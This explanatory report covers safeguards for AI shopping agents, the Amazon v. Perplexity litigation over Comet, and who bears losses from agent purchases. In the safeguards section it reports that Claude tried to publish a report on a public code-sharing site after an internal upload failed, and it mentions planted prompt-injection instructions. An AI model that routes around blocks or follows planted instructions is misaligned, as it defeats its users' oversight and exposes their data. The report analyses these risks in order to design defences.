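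Anthropic's programming agent compromises between automatic checks and manual approval. When the check blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it goes back to asking for manual approval.

To notice an unsuitable television, a monitor would also need the user's preference profile, which means giving a second program access to private information.

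### Spending and site limits

A limit enforced outside the agent, such as a cap on a card, doesn't depend on the user's attention or on any model's judgement. But a $600 limit won't stop the agent from buying a refurbished set for $580.

An agent limited to $100 per purchase can still spend $1,000 in ten purchases, so the user also needs to set a monthly limit. A list of approved sites doesn't stop the agent from sharing too much about the user with an approved shop. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) makes the general point that the potential damage grows with the permissions a user grants.

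An agent may also look for a way around a barrier. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, so Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. An automatic check stopped it. A limit should therefore cover the outcome, such as the report leaving the company, and not just one way of causing it.

### Notices, logs and undo

Notices help only if the user reads them before the harm becomes permanent. In the keyboard sale, the owner learned about the pickup only after it happened.

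Logs are more useful for finding out what went wrong, provided that software records the agent's actions directly rather than relying on the agent's description of them. The pizza order shows why this matters. Hossain and colleagues' monitor keeps such a record. Since few people will read hundreds of entries, *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends highlighting important actions, unexpected behaviour and the resources an agent has used.

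Undo is the modern form of Weld and Etzioni's restore rule. They expected tidying up to be fairly easy for software because most actions have an opposite, such as compressing and uncompressing a file. This is less true of shopping. An agent can easily empty a basket, but returning a television takes effort, and a user can't take back an address once a stranger has seen it.

Designers can make some actions reversible by delaying them. If an agent told the user about an order an hour before placing it, the user could cancel without relying on the shop's returns policy. A delay wouldn't work for concert tickets that sell out in minutes, or for a user who never reads the notice.

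### More autonomy or fixed limits?

As agents become more reliable, the case for having users approve every action gets weaker. If the error rate fell from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, a user with 40 prompts a day would see about one mistake a month and would probably stop looking for mistakes. At 16 seconds each, the prompts would still take 11 minutes a day.

The earlier calculation of when to ask assumed that the user's answer would be right, but asking is worth less if users miss mistakes. Suppose answering a prompt takes 20 cents' worth of the user's attention and they catch 30% of mistakes. If the agent's error rate is 1%, asking is worthwhile only when a mistake would cost more than about $67. At an error rate of 0.1%, the threshold is about $667. So a more reliable agent should be able to buy groceries without asking, but it should still ask before moving someone's savings.

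Supporters of fixed limits can reply that an average error rate doesn't predict rare disasters well, such as a successful prompt injection. The user can tighten the settings after a reversible mistake, but may get no second chance after an irreversible one. Meta reasons similarly in its "Agents Rule of Two", which limits the risky abilities an agent may combine. Meta argues that following the rule reduces the severity of attacks "deterministically", so the protection doesn't depend on a model spotting each attack.

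Fixed limits also have drawbacks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that isolating an agent from other systems is safe but takes a lot of maintenance, because somebody must configure each new ability. If limits are too tight, people may remove them altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission prompts bypassed.

Anthropic's product already combines the two approaches. Its automatic check lets most actions proceed, but its designers intend it never to approve sending code or secrets outside. A user who wants to do that must leave the automatic mode or run the command personally. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. Similarly, the evidence supports letting a shopping agent search, compare and fill baskets freely, with firm limits on what it can spend and disclose.

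The table matches the main causes of failure with the safeguards most likely to catch them.

| Cause of failure | Most useful safeguards | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misjudges a preference | Approval step that shows the important features; free returns | The user overlooks the word "refurbished" |
| The user and the software understand a permission differently | Approval before each disclosure or meeting, even with a standing permission | The user approves out of habit |
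| The agent has a false belief, such as which chat is open | Prompt or second model that checks the actual recipient | Two recipients have similar names |
| The agent works around a barrier | Limits enforced outside the agent; second model | The agent finds a route that nobody blocked |
| A page contains a planted instruction | Second model; spending and site limits; restricted access to accounts | The harmful action looks like an ordinary purchase |
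| Several permitted steps add up to a forbidden result | Record of where data came from; summary of the consequence | The data pass through too many files to follow |
| Nobody notices a mistake | Prompt notice; independent log; delay or undo | The harm is permanent before anyone reads the notice |

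## Who may send an agent to a website, and who pays for its mistakes?

Users can limit what their agent does, but it mostly acts on other people's websites, and the owners may not want it there. If the agent buys the wrong television, the user, the shop, the bank or the agent's provider has to bear the loss. The main US case on access is *Amazon v. Perplexity*, in which the courts have so far made only preliminary rulings.

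### How Comet shops on Amazon

Perplexity, an AI search company, opened its Comet browser to the public on 2 October 2025. Comet has an optional assistant that can search Amazon, compare products and buy them through the user's account.

On 31 October, Amazon (2025) sent Perplexity a letter demanding that it stop disguising Comet as Google Chrome, identify its agents and respect Amazon's decisions about them. Amazon's technical blocks failed, and it sued in November. In its complaint, quoted by the blog Educated Guesswork, Amazon alleges that the agent "covertly poses as a human customer".

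Much of the case turned on which computers contact Amazon. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla and three other organisations joined in support of Perplexity, divides Comet into a browser and an assistant on the user's computer, and AI models on Perplexity's servers. They work together as follows:

1. The browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
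2. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers with the user's instructions.
3. A model on those servers chooses the next step and sends it back.
4. The assistant carries out the step in the browser, which contacts Amazon again if necessary.

According to the brief, the user's Amazon password stays on their device, but screenshots of account pages may reveal past orders to Perplexity. PPC Land's *Why Amazon's $69 billion ad business hangs on a browser lawsuit* reports that Perplexity says it encrypts these images and deletes them within 30 days. It also reports that Amazon's expert conceded that Perplexity's servers made no direct requests to Amazon.

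### The injunction and the appeal

Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 law against hacking, and under a similar California law. To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, a temporary order that lasts until the court decides the case. She called it a close question but found that Amazon would probably win, because users' permission to enter their accounts wasn't a substitute for Amazon's own permission. The order barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's protected systems and required the company to destroy the data they had obtained there, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over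 Comet Browser Access*. PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* reports that the judge also refused to make Amazon post a $1 billion bond to cover Perplexity's possible losses.

The ban never took effect. Judge Chesney had delayed it for a week, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused it before the week ended, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

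On 4 August, three Ninth Circuit judges threw out the injunction. They reasoned that to "access" a computer means to enter it, and that Perplexity's servers never entered Amazon's. They also found that the assistant itself couldn't be accessing Amazon, because the CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which they read as meaning a person. They considered the assistant a tool, however advanced, and concluded that the user "accesses" Amazon with its help. The California claim failed for the same reason.

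WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes a second argument, based on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. The CFAA is a criminal law as well as a basis for lawsuits, so if Perplexity had broken it, users might have committed a crime by helping.

Perplexity had compared its assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout, and Amazon replied that an agent does far more than a traditional browser. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, notes that the judges didn't choose between these views. They also thought Amazon's evidence of harm was weak. Part of this evidence was that the assistant might not pick the best price or product (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party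 Websites Under CFAA*, 2026), which is a real risk, but mainly for the user.

Amazon asked the judges to reconsider, arguing that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against rogue agents (MLex, 2026). The court refused on 10 September. The judges had written in August that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

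### Two earlier cases

Website owners had done better in two earlier cases. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), Bidder's Edge ran a crawler that copied auction listings from eBay and other sites so people could compare them in one place. The crawler visited eBay about 100,000 times a day, which eBay put at up to 1.53% of the requests it received. When eBay blocked the crawler's IP addresses, Bidder's Edge used others.

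eBay won a preliminary injunction for trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone's movable property, in this case its servers. The crawler had done little measurable harm, but the judge feared that many other companies would copy it if the court allowed it to continue. This argument later became harder to make in California. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the state's supreme court required actual damage to a computer or interference with how it works.

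*Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) resembles Amazon's case more closely. Power ran a website that combined people's social media accounts, and users gave it their Facebook passwords. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop and blocked its IP addresses, but Power carried on. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the Ninth Circuit ruled that a site can withdraw a company's permission even if users have shared their passwords, and that access after such a letter is unauthorised. The court added that breaking a site's terms of use isn't enough by itself to violate the CFAA.

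Amazon had sent a letter too, but the judges held that this case was different because of which computers contacted the site.

| Case | What contacted the site | Main claim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* | The company's crawler | Trespass to chattels | Preliminary injunction for eBay |
| *Facebook v. Power Ventures* | The company's own systems | CFAA | Power liable for access after the letter |
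| *Amazon v. Perplexity* | A browser on the user's computer | CFAA | Preliminary injunction thrown out |

This distinction is slightly odd. An agent that buys a television through the user's laptop affects Amazon in much the same way as one that buys it through a browser in a data centre, but the laptop agent's provider is less likely to be liable under the CFAA. The rule therefore favours agents that work through the user's laptop, even though they stop working when it is off.

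### What is still undecided

The Ninth Circuit decided only whether Amazon was likely to win on the evidence so far. It wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and sent the case back to the district court. The court confirmed in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Law professor Eric Goldman quotes the footnote in comments published with McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026).

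Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that the new complaint relies more on contract law than the earlier one and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did. If Amazon can prove that those servers contacted Amazon's servers directly, the August ruling would lose its main factual basis.

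For a contract claim, Amazon must show that Perplexity itself is bound by the Conditions of Use that Amazon's customers accepted when they opened their accounts. If it can't, it could argue that Perplexity wrongfully caused customers to break their agreements. WSGR Data Advisor lists this claim, tortious interference, among those the court left open, along with trespass to chattels.

In the same comments, Goldman asks whether Amazon could also sue users after the ruling, since they are the ones accessing the site. A shop seems unlikely to sue many of its own customers, but it could close their accounts.

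On 20 September, the day before it filed the amended complaint, Amazon began using its terms to block Meta's agent Muse. Users who sent Muse to the shop saw a message that "an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon’s Conditions of Use". Manic (2026), in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*, explains that Amazon couldn't list Muse in its robots.txt file because Muse had no name of its own. He also treats the CFAA as no longer available to Amazon. That may go too far, because Muse's browser runs on a virtual machine that Meta provides, not on the user's computer. Cooley warns that agents designed this way carry greater legal risk.

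### What the shop and the user each want

Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision whether to take part. Perplexity would say that Comet is more like a browser, and that nobody needs a shop's permission to choose a browser. Neither comparison fits perfectly, because a delivery app sells a service under its own name and a browser doesn't decide what to buy.

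Amazon's security concern is reasonable, because an agent logged in to a customer's account can see their orders and address, and a planted instruction might make it misuse them. Constantin reports that Amazon also says that Muse appears to store customers' login details, while Meta says that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods. But Comet stores passwords much as an ordinary browser does, and the appeals court found Amazon's security arguments unconvincing.

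Server load is a weaker objection to agents that each shop for one person. If each agent opens 20 pages, it would take 5,000 of them a day to match the Bidder's Edge crawler, and many of the shoppers would have opened some of those pages themselves anyway. Load would matter more if agents checked prices every few minutes.

Advertising is probably a large part of the dispute. PPC Land values Amazon's advertising business at $69 billion, and an agent that ignores sponsored products makes those advertisements worth less. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) quotes Perplexity accusing Amazon of being "more interested in serving you ads, sponsored results". Amazon objects that agents bypass its personalised pages and show people products that don't reflect their shopping history. But an agent with a good preference profile might well predict the user's tastes better than one shop can.

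If agents identified themselves, sites could more easily investigate fraud and separate agents from people in their statistics. But sites could also block those agents easily, and a shop with its own shopping assistant has a reason to block competitors. Developers would have less reason to disguise their agents if the law required shops to admit those that identified themselves and behaved well.

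### When a wrong order binds the user

Suppose a user lets an agent buy a television without further approval but tells it never to buy anything refurbished. The agent buys a refurbished set for $580. The shop labelled the set correctly and didn't know about the user's rule.

In the United States, the order is probably binding. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program that acts without a person reviewing each action. Such programs can form a contract even if no person knew what the programs were doing or read the terms. Under the official comments, the program is a tool, and the person who uses it is generally responsible for the results. The Ninth Circuit's description of Comet is similar.

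The federal E-SIGN Act similarly prevents a court from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it. But it adds a condition that the agent's action must be legally attributable to the person it would bind. If a thief took over the agent, the user could argue that the order wasn't theirs. That argument is much harder to make when the user's own agent ignored an instruction, because the shop couldn't see the instruction.

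The model law's exception for mistakes may not help here. It lets an individual cancel after making an error while dealing with another party's electronic agent, if that program gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. The person must also report the error promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods and not have benefited from them. The rule would suit someone who typed "11" instead of "1" at a checkout with no review page. In the television example, the user's own agent made the mistake, and the shop probably showed it a review page.

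Ordinary contract law also lets a buyer escape some mistakes that the seller should have noticed. The shop might have had reason to suspect an error if the agent had ordered 40 televisions for a flat, but an order for one refurbished television would not look wrong.

A shop's own agent can bind the shop in much the same way. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal made the airline compensate a passenger after its chatbot misstated the refund rules. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

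### Trying to get the money back

The user would probably start with the shop. US federal law gives no general right to return an unwanted online purchase, so whether the user can return the set depends on the shop's returns policy. If the shop accepts it, the user may only have to pay the return postage.

Otherwise, the user might ask the bank to treat the payment as unauthorised, but they will probably lose. For debit cards, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act protects consumers when another person starts a transfer without authority and the consumer gets no benefit. If the agent is a tool, the consumer arguably started the transfer. If the agent's provider counts as another person, the protection still doesn't apply, because it excludes transfers by anyone the consumer has given a means of payment until the consumer tells the bank to stop them. Under the official commentary, a consumer is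 fully liable when a relative or co-worker with permission to use the card exceeds that permission.

US law limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. But the limit doesn't apply if the person using the card had actual, implied or apparent authority. Authority is apparent when the cardholder's conduct leads the shop to reasonably believe it exists. Saving a card in a shopping agent could easily create that belief.

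It is harder to say who should pay when an attacker plants instructions that the agent follows, which is called prompt injection. US regulators treat a transfer as unauthorised if a fraudster tricks someone into giving up their bank codes and uses them to make the transfer. In a prompt injection, the attacker may only change what an authorised agent buys, without ever obtaining the card or any code. The user has a strong moral case for a refund, but the rules don't clearly cover this situation.

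The bank could also try a chargeback, which reverses the payment under the card network's rules. It would recover the money from the shop's bank, which normally takes it from the shop. This should work if the shop sold a refurbished set as new, but not if it described the set accurately and delivered it.

The user's remaining option is to claim against the agent's provider, arguing that it broke a promise, such as one to ask before every purchase. The user would need to prove what they had told the agent, and the provider's terms may limit what it owes. A human assistant who ignored instructions could be personally liable to their employer, but software has no money to pay damages.

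A good argument for making providers cover such mistakes is that they can improve their agents and spread the losses across many customers. If 1 purchase in 50 were wrong and each mistake cost $30 on average, covering every mistake would cost 60 cents per purchase. The main drawback is that some users would blame the agent for purchases they had wanted at the time and later regretted. A provider would therefore need a reliable record of what the user had asked for.

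### What signed payment records prove

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is a shared format for such records. In the version Google announced in September 2025, the main records are digitally signed "mandates". A digital signature is a code made with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, and the check fails if even one character of the record has changed.

If the user is present, they sign a Cart Mandate that lists the exact products and price. If they want the agent to buy later without them, they sign an Intent Mandate that sets conditions, such as the type of product and the maximum price. A Payment Mandate then shows the card network and the bank that an agent was involved and whether the user was present. This would give banks some of the information they normally lack.

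The signatures show that somebody with the user's key approved a particular text, but not that the user read or understood it, or that it contained everything the user cared about. The table applies this to the television.

| Signed instruction | What happened | What the records prove | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55-inch television, at most $600 | The agent bought a set labelled refurbished for $580 | The agent kept to the written limits | Whether the user must keep it |
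| The same, new only | The agent bought a set labelled refurbished for $580 | The agent broke a limit | Whether the provider, shop or bank pays |
| The same, new only | The shop listed the set as new but sent a refurbished one | The shop offered a new set | What was in the box |

In the first case, the record weakens the user's complaint, because it shows that they signed an instruction allowing the purchase. In the second, it is strong evidence of a mistake. But AP2 is a technical format, and contracts, card network rules and payment law still determine who bears the loss. A network could decide, for instance, that the provider pays whenever a basket breaks a signed limit, and the signed records would make that rule much easier to apply.

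### The UK and the European Union

Buyers in the UK and the EU can more easily undo an agent's purchase. According to the UK government's guidance for online shops on GOV.UK, customers can cancel within 14 days of receiving their goods and then have another 14 days to send them back. Your Europe, the EU's advice site, describes the same 14-day right, and buyers needn't give a reason, so they can cancel whether or not the agent made a mistake. The user may have to pay for return postage, and the shop can reduce the refund if the user has used the television more than was needed to test it.

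Since 19 June 2026, EU law has also required online sellers to provide a clearly labelled function for withdrawing from a contract. An agent with the user's permission could presumably use it to undo its own purchase.

Payment rules are similar in the UK and the EU. A payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the way they agreed with their bank. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, though the payer may have to bear up to £35 (UK) or €50 (EU), and more if they were grossly negligent. The bank's record that somebody used the card isn't necessarily enough to prove consent. However, a user who agreed to let an agent make a series of payments may also have consented to one it made by mistake.

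Another rule might help some of these users. If they authorised a card payment without specifying the exact amount, and the shop took more than they could reasonably have expected, they have eight weeks to ask the bank for a refund. This could apply if a user asked for "a television" and the agent spent $2,000, but not if the agent spent $580 of a $600 budget.

Banks in the UK and the EU must generally check a customer's identity in two ways before an online payment, and tie the approval to the amount and the recipient. Unless an exemption applies, this gives the customer an approval step that the agent doesn't control, though the step needn't show anything about the product.

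The 14-day right doesn't cover concert tickets for a particular date or goods made to order. It also applies only to purchases from businesses, so someone whose agent buys a used television from a private seller usually can't return it just because it was the wrong one.
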